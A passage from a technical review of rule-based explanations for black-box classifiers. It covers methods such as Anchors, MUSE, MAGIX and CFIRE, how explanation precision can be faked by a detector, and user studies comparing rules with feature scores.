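The effect on a rule's precision is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of altered cases satisfying the premise that the detector mistakes for real ones. Then

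measured precision = q · (precision under g) + (1 − q) · (precision under h)

Suppose a refused applicant lives in the district and has missed two payments. The candidate rule "if at least two missed payments, then refuse" is always right under h. If it is right only 40% of the time under g, and the detector misses 5% of the altered cases, the measured precision is 0.05 · 0.40 + 0.95 · 1.00 = 0.97. The rule passes the 95% threshold, and the auditor sees no sign of the district.

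Rules are harder to fake than this example suggests, because a rule must give the instance's real output. Suppose another applicant from the district has missed no payments, but the bank refuses her. Because h approves most altered versions of her application, no short rule for "refuse" reaches the threshold. Anchors will keep adding conditions until the altered versions look like her real application, and the auditor will see a very long rule. LORE's tree may predict "approve" for her, which shows up as a failed hit. A list of LIME scores contains no such warning unless someone checks whether the linear model gives the right output for the instance.

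How easily the detector can recognise artificial cases also depends on how the explanation method generates them. Many of LORE's mutated cases are easy to recognise. With Anchors, if the premise has a single condition, the altered case differs from a real application in at most one feature, so the detector has little evidence that it is artificial.

Moradi and Samwald's method never triggers the detector, and neither does MES when it samples real customers. But both might still report missed payments as the reason if people in the district also tend to miss payments. The detector cannot fool exact methods, since the formula they analyse includes it, but these methods need the bank to hand over the classifier it really uses.

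An auditor who has past applications and the bank's decisions on them can test any suspicious rule without making any queries. In the example, the rule about missed payments would be right for 40% of the real applicants it covers instead of 97%.

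## Combining single rules into a short rule set

A single precise rule often covers very few cases, while explaining every case separately can produce thousands of rules, too many to read. Someone who wants to know how a classifier behaves in general needs a rule set, a small collection of rules that covers most cases.

A good rule set has few rules, few conditions per rule, high coverage, little overlap between rules and high fidelity, but improving one usually makes another worse. Dropping a condition raises a rule's coverage but can lower its precision. Adding rules also raises coverage, but it makes the set longer and overlap more likely.

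### Choosing anchors greedily

The simplest approach is to generate a rule for every case in a sample and keep the best few. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the K anchors that together cover the most validation cases. There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 anchors from 1,000, so they add anchors greedily, each time picking the one that covers the most cases not yet covered.

Suppose there are five cases and four anchors, and K is 2.

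| Anchor | Cases covered | New cases in round 1 | New cases in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | already chosen |
| B | 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |

The method picks A and then D, which together cover all five cases. B, C and D have the same coverage, but B covers no new cases once A is in the set.

Anchor C would add two cases to an empty set, one case after A, and none after A and D. A rule never adds more cases to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. This property, called submodularity or diminishing returns, gives the greedy method a guarantee.

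1. Let M be the number of cases that the best possible K anchors cover, and c the number covered so far.
2. The best K anchors together cover at least M − c cases that the current set misses, so at least one of them would add (M − c)/K or more.
3. The greedy choice adds at least as many, so each round shrinks the shortfall M − c to at most (1 − 1/K) of its previous size.
4. After K rounds the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ · M, which is always below M/e, or 37% of M.

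The greedy set therefore covers at least 63% as many cases as the best set of the same size, and at least 75% as many when K = 2. Suppose a fifth anchor, E, covers cases 2, 3 and 4, and the method happens to pick it over A in the first round. Any second anchor then adds at most one case, so the method covers four cases instead of five, or 80% of the best result.

For the boosted trees on the recidivism data, an average anchor covers 4.8% of the test cases, but ten anchors chosen greedily cover roughly 50%, leaving about half the cases with no rule. Ten average anchors could cover at most 48% even with no overlap, so some of the chosen anchors must be broader than average. The guarantee applies only to the number of validation cases covered. The selection doesn't depend on which outputs the anchors predict, so all ten could predict the same one.

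### Scoring the whole set

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that scores a rule set on several qualities at once and produces rules with two levels. An outer condition selects a group, such as smokers who do not exercise, and inner rules give the classifier's output for people in that group. Users can choose the features for the outer conditions.

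MUSE maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

- a penalty for every case to which a rule gives the wrong output
- a reward for every case that at least one rule covers
- a penalty for every case that two rules share
- a penalty for every condition
- a penalty for using the same feature in both levels

In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules and five outer groups, with at most seven conditions in each part of a rule.

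Adding a rule can lower this score, so the 63% guarantee does not apply. MUSE instead uses a search that deletes and swaps rules, which guarantees about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee means very little because, with equal weights, an empty rule set already gets more than half of the maximum score. MUSE keeps every term positive by subtracting each penalty from its largest possible value, and an empty rule set incurs no penalties.

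The experimental results are better evidence. For a five-layer network that diagnoses depression, MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of ten conditions per rule. Such rules are still not short, but the other methods needed at least 20 conditions. MUSE's rule sets covered 95 to 98% of cases, with an overlap of 1 to 2%. These two results largely reflect tuning, because Lakkaraju and colleagues set the weights to keep coverage above 95% and overlap below 5%.

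### MAGIX: evolving rules from local conditions

MUSE takes its candidate conditions from combinations of feature values that are common in the data. Puri, Gupta and colleagues (2017) object in *MAGIX* that common conditions do not necessarily distinguish one output from another. Their method instead takes conditions from LIME and runs separately for each output.

1. Divide numerical features into bands.
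2. Run LIME on cases with this output and collect the conditions it reports, until every such case satisfies at least one of them.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to combine the conditions into rules. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records which conditions it includes. Two values of one category become alternatives, as in "country is US or India".
4. Discard any rule whose correctly covered cases all fall under a more precise rule, and any rule that does no better than chance on held-out data.
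5. Sort the remaining rules by mutual information, and skip a rule if the Jaccard similarity between its cases and those of a rule already on the list is above 50%.

The fitness function is mutual information, made negative for rules that indicate the wrong class. The 2017 version also subtracts the share of available conditions that the rule uses, so the penalty for length depends on how many conditions LIME found. Each condition in a rule lowers its fitness by 0.01 if 100 are available, but by 0.1 if only ten are. With ten available, a two-condition rule would lose 0.2, which is more than the 0.163 bits of mutual information for the rule about spending $500 abroad in the credit card example.

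Adding more rules does not always help. On a dataset of car evaluations, five rules matched a random forest on 86% of test cases and ten rules matched it on 90%. With 20 rules, the match fell to 89% because some of the added rules gave wrong outputs.

Verma and Gupta compared a later version of MAGIX with other methods on ten datasets. The table shows the percentage of held-out cases for which 20 rules matched the classifier's output.

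| Dataset | Possible outputs | MAGIX | MUSE | Anchors | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 94.2 |
| Forest | 6 | 71.8 | 19.8 | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Character | 10 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 14.0 | 30.6 |
| Car | 4 | 92.8 | 87.0 | 50.9 | 77.7 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 98.0 | 76.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |

MAGIX had the best score on eight of the ten datasets, but the test counted every uncovered case as an error, which put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. A full decision tree gives an output for every case, but a tree with ten levels can have over 1,000 paths, and keeping only 20 of them leaves many cases without a rule. MUSE normally assigns a default output to uncovered cases, but the test counted those cases as errors too.

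Mutual information contributed less than the overall results suggest. Replacing it with the F1 score changed the result by under three points on nine of the datasets, and F1 did slightly better on three of them. The difference was large only on the forest data, at 71.8 against 46.5.

The rules also depend on the data that produced them. The MAGIX score on the Statlog data fell from 99.6 to 81.7 when the experimenters drew each feature's value independently, which breaks the correlations between features, and to 33.0 when they made all values equally likely. As with MES, a rule can match the classifier's predictions by using a correlated feature that the classifier ignores, but it stops matching when the correlation is gone.

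### Merging similar rules

A program can also merge local rules instead of choosing among them. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed merging local explanations from the bottom up, which produces a tree of merges. The program then selects explanations from this tree that together cover all the original ones and balance fidelity against the number and size of the rules. GLocalX, which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues published in 2021, follows this approach. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX as hierarchically aggregating similar local explanations.

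Suppose LORE explains one clerk's denial with the rule {clerk, income ≤ 900} → deny and another's with {clerk, income ≤ 950} → deny. A merged rule with the limit at 950 covers everyone the two rules covered. But if the classifier approves people like the first clerk at an income of 920, the merged rule is wrong about them.

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) raises a related objection to clustering local rules: methods usually generate them independently, so rules for nearby cases may be inconsistent. Merging can hide such an inconsistency without resolving it. A program should therefore remeasure a merged rule's precision on real cases instead of relying on the original rules' precision.

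### CFIRE: from feature scores to boxes

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds rule sets from feature scores, so the local explanations do not have to be rules. It handles each output separately.

1. Calculate feature scores for every case with this output. A feature counts as important for a case if it has more than 1% of the total score, ignoring signs.
2. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these cases.
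3. For each set, take the cases in which all its features are important, and draw the smallest box around them. With income and missed payments, the box might be "income from 12,000 to 19,000 and two to five missed payments".
4. If the box also contains cases with other outputs, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes, allowing a few errors.
5. Choose boxes greedily until they cover the cases with this output.

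Step 2 keeps only closed sets, which are sets that would lose a supporting case if any feature were added. If missed payments are important only in cases where income is important too, {missed payments} is not closed, but {income, missed payments} may be. In the paper's small example with five features, this reduces 19 frequent sets to seven. The step also favours more specific boxes, since a closed set includes every feature its supporting cases share.

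The greedy step is necessary because finding the smallest set of boxes that makes no errors is NP-complete. The boxes never extend beyond the observed cases, which makes the rules more trustworthy where they apply but leaves some cases uncovered. An applicant with eight missed payments would fall outside the example box, although the bank would almost certainly refuse her too.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, because networks that predict equally well can differ in how easy they are to explain. They compared CFIRE with greedily chosen anchors, once with the same limit on the number of rules and once with as many anchors as were needed to reach maximum coverage. The table shows averages for five datasets. The F1 score reflects both errors and gaps in coverage.

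| Dataset | CFIRE, F1 | CFIRE, rules | Anchors, F1 with the same limit | Anchors, F1 without a limit | Anchors, rules without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc (credit) | 0.86 | 14.0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 68.5 |
| Spambase | 0.87 | 9.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 21.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.88 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 12.9 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 10.4 |
| Beans | 0.91 | 34.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 64.0 |

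Unlimited anchors did better than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets, but they usually needed many more rules. On the credit data, their F1 was 0.03 higher, but they used almost five times as many rules. CFIRE was also faster on nearly every dataset. On the spam data, it took about three minutes, while Anchors took over two hours.

For all but 13 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule for every output and had better than chance precision overall. Anchors with the same limit failed to do both for 564. Much of that difference probably comes from the selection step, since CFIRE chooses rules for each output separately, while the greedy method for anchors can fill the whole limit with rules for the most common output. Running the greedy method once per output would be an easy improvement.

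### The choice of local explainer

CFIRE can use scores from any local explainer. Müller and colleagues tried LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's derivatives, so it does not work on a true black box. The choice of explainer made little difference to F1 scores on some datasets and a lot on others.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
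|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Ionosphere | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Diggle | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

No explainer was reliable on all the networks. KernelSHAP usually gave accurate rules, but it failed the test for complete rule sets on 95 of the 700 networks, including 49 of the 50 trained on the ionosphere data. LIME failed on 50 networks and Integrated Gradients on 26. CFIRE failed so rarely because it normally runs all three and keeps the rule set that best matches the classifier on the input cases.

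This solves the problem of accuracy but doesn't establish which features the network uses. For one network that identifies iris species, the LIME version of CFIRE recognised the species setosa by the length and width of its petals. The version with Integrated Gradients used three separate ranges of sepal width, though the gaps between them probably reflect the small sample of 38 flowers. The two complete rule sets had almost the same precision, 0.939 and 0.933, and a botanist who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

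### Rules in a language model's words

*BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.2 to make rules easier to read. The rules come from BoolXAI, a program that learns logical formulas from data. These formulas are the classifier, so there is no separate black box to imitate. They can include conditions such as "at least three of these five features", which a decision tree would need 19 splits to express. The language model selects features before training, suggests round thresholds, and puts the finished formulas into ordinary language.

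The experiment used one dataset, which records whether a bank's customers subscribed to a product after a marketing call. The language model removed four of the 20 features, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for subscribers and non-subscribers) stayed at about 86%. It also suggested 400 seconds instead of 393 as a threshold for call length, with no loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues assessed readability by counting conditions and judging the thresholds and wording themselves. They did not test the explanations on readers.

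They argue that basing the text on a formula reduces the risk that the language model invents reasons, but their own example suggests otherwise. The formula predicts a subscription if the call lasted over 550 seconds, the bank last contacted the customer at most 100 days ago, or the month is March. The language model's explanation adds, without any support from the formula, that customers may have had more money in March because of tax refunds.

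The text can also sound too certain. In one explanation, a customer "will subscribe" because of a recent contact. Yet the paper lists six similar formulas, and only 34 to 42% of the customers each one selected did subscribe. The formula with that percentage beside it would be more useful to a reader.

### When rules conflict or none applies

MAGIX, MUSE and CFIRE all resolve conflicts in roughly the same way, by following the rule with the highest precision, which is the share of the cases it covers where it matches the classifier. Because precision is an average over all those cases, the chosen rule can be wrong for most of the cases where two rules conflict. Suppose one rule, "guarantor → approve", covers 300 applicants with nine exceptions, a precision of 97%. Another, "two missed payments and income under 20,000 → refuse", covers 20 applicants with one exception, a precision of 95%. Ten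 applicants satisfy both premises, and the classifier refuses nine of them. These nine are all the exceptions to the guarantor rule, and the tenth is the only exception to the other rule. Following the more precise rule therefore gives the wrong output for nine of the ten.

A program that has the classifier's outputs can check for this by measuring both rules on the overlap alone. It could then add "unless the applicant has missed two payments and earns under 20,000" to the guarantor rule, though this makes the rule longer. Müller and colleagues suggest attaching a certainty score to areas where rules conflict, which would at least warn the reader. The problem arises only when someone uses the rules to predict an unknown output. An applicant who already has her decision can ignore any rule with the opposite outcome.

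For cases that no rule covers, MUSE predicts the classifier's most common output among the uncovered training cases. This can greatly increase measured fidelity. If ten rules cover half of all cases with 96% precision, they match the classifier on 48% of cases. A default that matches the classifier on 60% of the rest adds another 30 points, for a fidelity of 78%. However, the default gives no reason for the classifier's output in the cases it covers.

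An ordered list of rules avoids both problems, because the first matching rule decides and a final "otherwise" covers everyone else. But the list is harder to use, because a reader must check that the first seven rules do not match before applying the eighth.

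## Whether people read rules more easily than feature scores

A rule can match the classifier closely and still be useless to a reader who misapplies it. The argument for rules is that a reader only has to check conditions, whereas with a list of feature scores she has to add up numbers and judge whether they still hold for a different case. Researchers have tested this on people several times, with conflicting results.

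### One new applicant, read both ways

Suppose a reader knows both explanations of the refusal in the first section and wants to predict what the classifier will do with another applicant. The rule is "if at least two missed payments and income under 20,000, then refuse". The four feature scores together raise the classifier's output from its average of 0.40 to 0.95, and the classifier refuses anyone whose output is above 0.5.

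| Feature | New applicant | Condition in the rule | Old score | Reader's adjusted guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | holds | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Yearly income | 24,000 | fails | +0.22 | −0.10 |
| Loan requested | 3,000 | none | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Years in current job | 8 | none | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Total, with the average of 0.40 | | no prediction | 0.95 | 0.46 |

With the rule, she checks two conditions and finds that the second fails, so she knows the rule does not apply. With the scores, if she reuses the old ones, she gets a total of 0.95 and predicts a refusal. If she guesses how the scores would change for a higher income, a smaller loan and a longer time in one job, she might get 0.46 and predict an approval. The list of scores does not show which total is right.

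A local linear model such as LIME's would give a definite total for the new applicant, but it has no stated limits on where it applies either. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people may misjudge how close a new case is to the explained one, and so apply a linear explanation where it does not hold. They also argue that the arithmetic takes effort.

The rule also has a drawback, because the reader still doesn't know what will happen to this applicant. If she has to make a prediction, even a doubtful total may be better than nothing.

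### What a rule leaves out

Suppose two refused applicants both satisfy the rule, but the classifier gives one a 0.97 probability of refusal and the other 0.55. Both receive the same explanation, so the second applicant can't learn from it that a small change to her application might get her the loan. The rule's precision doesn't help, because it is an average over everyone the rule covers. Shapley-value scores would show her the difference, since they add up to the classifier's output for her case.

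A long rule can suggest that a prediction is close to the decision boundary, as with the man whose anchor had nine conditions. But a reader who sees only one rule has nothing to compare its length with.

A rule also doesn't rank its conditions, which matters if the applicant wants to know what to improve first. But the rule gives an income threshold, which the scores don't.

This disagreement is older than machine learning. *Rules or Weights* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites research on human judgment in which people did well by adding up pieces of evidence, sometimes weighting them equally. Other research found that short, explicit rules could rival statistical regression when time or information was limited.

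### The Anchors study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first looked at ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new cases. They did the same with ten more cases after reading one explanation, and again after reading a second. Each student used anchors on one of two datasets, adult and recidivism, and LIME on the other.

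Participants also predicted how a program would answer questions about two pictures, with anchors for one picture and LIME for the other. For this task, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before seeing explanations and 20 after. Both kinds of explanation had at most five words or conditions.

Students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, precision is the percentage of their predictions that matched the classifier's, and "attempted" is the percentage of cases for which they made a prediction.

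| Task | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME | Attempted, anchors | Attempted, LIME | Seconds, anchors | Seconds, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one explanation | 100.0 | 68.3 | 43.1 | 89.2 | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Adult, two explanations | 87.4 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 78.5 | 10.5 | 37.8 |
| Recidivism, one explanation | 97.8 | 98.1 | 24.6 | 55.4 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| Recidivism, two explanations | 95.8 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 63.1 | 19.2 | 24.4 |
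| First picture | 93.0 | 57.5 | 31.9 | 71.5 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Second picture | 98.9 | 76.3 | 27.3 | 54.2 | 3.7 | 11.1 |

Participants answered faster with anchors in every row of the table, the clearest result in the study. Part of the time saved may come from "I don't know" answers, since one failed condition is enough to show that a rule does not apply.

Precision was much higher with anchors in four rows and slightly higher with LIME in the other two. Those two differences are too small to favor LIME. If the students were split evenly, 13 of them were given ten cases each in every condition, so the 24.6% attempted on the recidivism data is 32 predictions. But the two rows show that people can be precise with LIME. On the recidivism data, precision with LIME was 98.1% after one explanation and fell to 72.9% after two, perhaps because students tried to combine two sets of weights. Many of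 them said anchors were easier to apply, especially with several explanations.

LIME also made some students overconfident. For the first picture, students attempted 39.8% of the questions without an explanation and were right 61.5% of the time. With LIME, they attempted 71.5% and were right 57.5% of the time.

Multiplying precision by the attempted share gives a rough count of correct predictions. With one explanation on the adult data, students using LIME got about 61 cases in 100 right and 28 wrong. Students using anchors got about 43 right and none wrong, and declined to answer the other 57. By this count, LIME led to more correct predictions than anchors in all six rows, but anchors led to far fewer wrong predictions in four rows and about as many in the other two.

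Which result is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Someone who advises people on whether to apply for a loan may prefer to say "I don't know" more often, while someone who must sort every application gains little from not answering. Ribeiro and colleagues treat precision as essential because people can hardly claim to understand a classifier if they are often confident and wrong. That is reasonable, but by the same standard, a person who can predict a quarter of the cases understands only a small part of the classifier.

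It is also unclear how much the students relied on the rules. In the test with simulated users, an average anchor on the adult data covered about 10% of cases, but students who had read one anchor attempted 43%. Either they saw an unusually broad anchor, or they also used what they learned from the ten predictions at the start.

### When readers must answer every case

Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to remove several weaknesses of earlier ones. They required people to make a prediction for every case, so that narrow explanations would not score better because people skipped the cases they didn't cover. They also compared people's accuracy when they saw the same examples with and without explanations, which separates the effect of the explanations from that of seeing more examples.

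A neural network trained on the adult data is right about 83% of the time, so a student who guesses from general knowledge whether a person earns over $50,000 will often match the network without understanding it. Hase and Bansal also changed the test cases, choosing them so that the network was wrong on half. A student who guesses this way then matches the network only half the time.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers in total. They saw LIME, anchors or one of three other types of explanation, for either the adult data or short film reviews. The study used two tests.

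In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the classifier's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the output for the altered version, then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. The alteration changed the output in half of the pairs.

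| | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | Change with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult data, both tests | 70.7% | +11.3 | +5.0 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Forward test, both datasets | 69.7% | +5.7 | +0.9 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 63.1% | +5.3 | +5.7 |

The only statistically significant change in the table is the gain of 11.3 percentage points with LIME on the adult data (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). The interval for anchors on the same data is about −4 to 14. These intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not establish that scores are better than rules, but it is evidence against the claim that rules are clearly better, at least for people who must answer every time.

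The result also conflicts less with the Anchors study than it first appears to. Students in that study made more correct predictions with LIME when every case is counted, as in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Anchors did best on a measure that rewards knowing when to decline to predict, but Hase and Bansal's students could not decline.

Students did poorly on one altered film review. The classifier labelled the original, which began "A bittersweet film", as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the classifier labelled it negative. The anchor did not apply to the altered review, so students who had been given it had to guess. LIME was no better, because it gave small weights to the words that changed. Across all types of explanation, seven of 13 answers were correct.

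Counterfactual rules of the kind LORE produces would suit this test better than anchors, but the experiment did not include any.

Combining explanations did not help much either, as accuracy on the adult data rose by only 0.3 points in a group that saw LIME, anchors and two other types of explanation together. The forward test may also have put every method at a disadvantage, since some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples.

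*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the human reader with a trained program, for which arithmetic is no harder than checking conditions. After 1,000 training cases, the program predicted the classifier's output correctly for 100% of test cases with LIME and 93.7% with anchors. Ease of reading cannot explain that difference, so LIME's explanations must have contained more usable information. But the program was given the explanation of each case it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal avoided in their forward test because a LIME explanation can give away the answer. The 2022 paper also quotes human accuracies of 81.9% with LIME and 75.8% with anchors as results of the forward test, although they match the averages over both tests on the adult data.

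### When the classifier's shape decides

A larger experiment from 2026 suggests that neither format is better for every classifier. Bin Rawshan and colleagues collected about 27,600 answers from 340 people, who saw a small decision tree, a list of weights, or both. The tree and the weights each described the whole classifier, so the weights were the same for every case. The main objection to scores, that readers don't know which cases they cover, therefore doesn't apply here, and the experiment mostly tests how well people can use each format.

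One neural network labelled wines as high or low quality from their chemistry, and a second labelled mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each used six features. Participants predicted the network's output in one task and changed a single feature to reverse the output in the other.

Readers do better with the format that can describe the classifier simply. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationship was less linear. This fits the earlier comparison of LORE and LIME on random forests.

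People who could see the tree used it well, but they predicted outputs significantly less accurately when they had to recall it. This drop did not occur with weights. A refused applicant can keep her letter and reread it, so forgetting matters less to her than to a doctor or loan officer who must apply what they remember to the next case.

In a preliminary study, 24 undergraduates described their reasoning aloud while they did the same tasks. Some of those who used weights multiplied and added, but rounded the numbers and ignored features with small effects. Others skipped the multiplication and remembered only which features counted for or against a label, then looked at whether the values were high or low. The claim that scores must be added up therefore exaggerates the work involved, at least when the answer is clear. One student said that choosing a label was hard when the total was close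 to zero.

Those who used the tree followed it from the top, comparing one value with one threshold at a time. From memory, some mixed up thresholds. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

Reversing an output was harder than predicting it. With weights, students estimated how far the total was from zero and divided that by the weight of one feature. For example, one student needed to lower the total by 290, and height had a weight of 90. The student worked out that height had to fall by a little over three and chose four. With the tree, students moved one feature across a threshold, usually the first or the last on the path. This takes less arithmetic, but crossing a threshold can lead to another branch with the same label. Some students repeated an earlier change, which was the least effective strategy in the main experiment.

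These results only partly apply to single rules. A tree with several branches is harder to remember than one anchor with two conditions, but the tree gives an output for every case, so people don't have to decide whether it applies.

### How length and layout affect readers

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared three rule-based descriptions of a neural network that diagnoses depression. Each of 33 people saw one description and answered five questions about it. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labeled "healthy" and, if not, what other conditions had to hold.

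| Description | Correct answers | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, with two levels | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Unordered rules | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Ordered list | 83.7% | 368.5 |

If the 33 people split evenly, the three groups gave about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers out of 55, so their accuracy differed by only a few answers. Their times differed much more. People took more than twice as long with the ordered list as with MUSE, which is consistent with the extra checking that ordered lists require. However, three algorithms produced the descriptions, so other differences, such as length, may also have contributed.

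Choosing rules to suit the question helped further. Another 11 people answered the same questions with versions of MUSE whose outer conditions used the features in the question. They got 98.3% right and took 78.3 seconds on average, about half as long as people with the standard version.

The study scored answers against the rules, not the network, so it measured how well people can read a set of rules. Someone could answer all five questions correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules didn't match it.

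Layout may matter as much as the choice of rules. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) report in *RuleMatrix* that an extensive experiment by Huysmans and colleagues found decision tables more effective than the other formats, but that other studies disagree. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, like the eight-row table for the loan with a guarantor. In the same experiment, people answered less accurately and less confidently as the representations grew larger, whatever the format.

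Ming and colleagues explain that long lists of rules in plain text are slow to use because readers must match the features of a case to those in each rule, and rules may mention different features in different orders. Their program displays every rule as a row and every feature as a column, so all conditions on income, for example, are in one column. Extracted lists can run to a few hundred rules, so the program also lets users hide those that cover few cases or are often wrong.

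No study has established a general limit on the number of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues repeat two cases, one of 41 rules and one of 29,050, but these are anecdotes, and the two users probably had different goals. An analyst searching for errors might go through thousands of rules over several weeks, but nobody would do so to understand one refusal. The total also matters less to someone who needs only the rule for her own case, if a program can find it for her.

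### Liking an explanation and understanding it

In the Anchors experiment, students mostly preferred the method they were more precise with. Afterward, 21 of the 26 said they preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for an output. LIME's average ratings were higher than those for anchors (5.36 against 4.99 on the adult data and 4.78 against 3.86 on film reviews), although the uncertainty is large. A high rating was not evidence that a student would make the right prediction. On the adult data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the best rated but hardly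 improved accuracy on the adult data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had also planned to test MUSE against LIME, but they gave up because the people they consulted found it almost impossible to answer questions about whole groups of patients with LIME. They instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. This is weak evidence about the formats in general, since the questions were about exactly the information that rules contain. People might have preferred LIME for a question about which feature mattered most for one patient.

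### Whether rules lead to better decisions

People can be able to predict a classifier's output without knowing when to follow it. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested both abilities, but they compared rules with examples of past cases and with no explanation, not with feature scores. The table shows what each group of researchers measured.

| Study | Readers | Formats | Outcomes measured |
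|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 26 | anchors, LIME | correct prediction, speed, preference |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | anchors, LIME and three others | correct prediction, ratings |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | 340 | tree, weights, both | correct prediction, reversing an output |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 33, 11 and 12 | types of rule set; LIME for preference only | correct reading, speed, preference |
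| van der Waa and colleagues | 45 and 45 | rules, examples, none | correct prediction, felt understanding, decisions |

In both of van der Waa and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined that they had diabetes and used a program that recommended insulin doses. The rule-based explanations were contrastive. For example, the program might recommend a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and add that it would have recommended a normal dose if the temperature were above 30 degrees.

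In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the program's advice. They then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and chose the factor they thought had decided it. Those who had seen rules were much better at choosing the factor than the other two groups. They were not significantly better at predicting the advice, perhaps because the situations were intuitive enough to predict without help. They also felt more strongly that they understood the program than people without explanations did, but across all participants this feeling was not correlated with correct predictions (r = −0.007).

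The second experiment measured people's decisions. Another 45 people used a version of the program that was right only two thirds of the time, which they learned from feedback on 18 practice cases. They then chose doses in 30 new situations using the program's advice and explanations. Neither rules nor examples led to significantly more correct doses than no explanation.

Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was clear for example-based explanations (p < 0.001) but borderline for rule-based ones (p = 0.049), and the analysis excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The number of factors in a rule may matter too. Van der Waa and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which people relied too much on the system when its rules had too many factors, and too much on themselves when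 the rules had too few.

A rule gave these participants the program's threshold but not the correct one. According to the experiment's medical rules, people need more insulin when the temperature is above 26 degrees, but the faulty program used 31. A participant who read the threshold of 31 in an explanation could not tell from it that the advice would be wrong at 28 degrees. She could learn that only from the feedback on earlier cases, which the group without explanations also received. Several participants said afterwards that the explanations were useful but did not include a causal reason for the advice.
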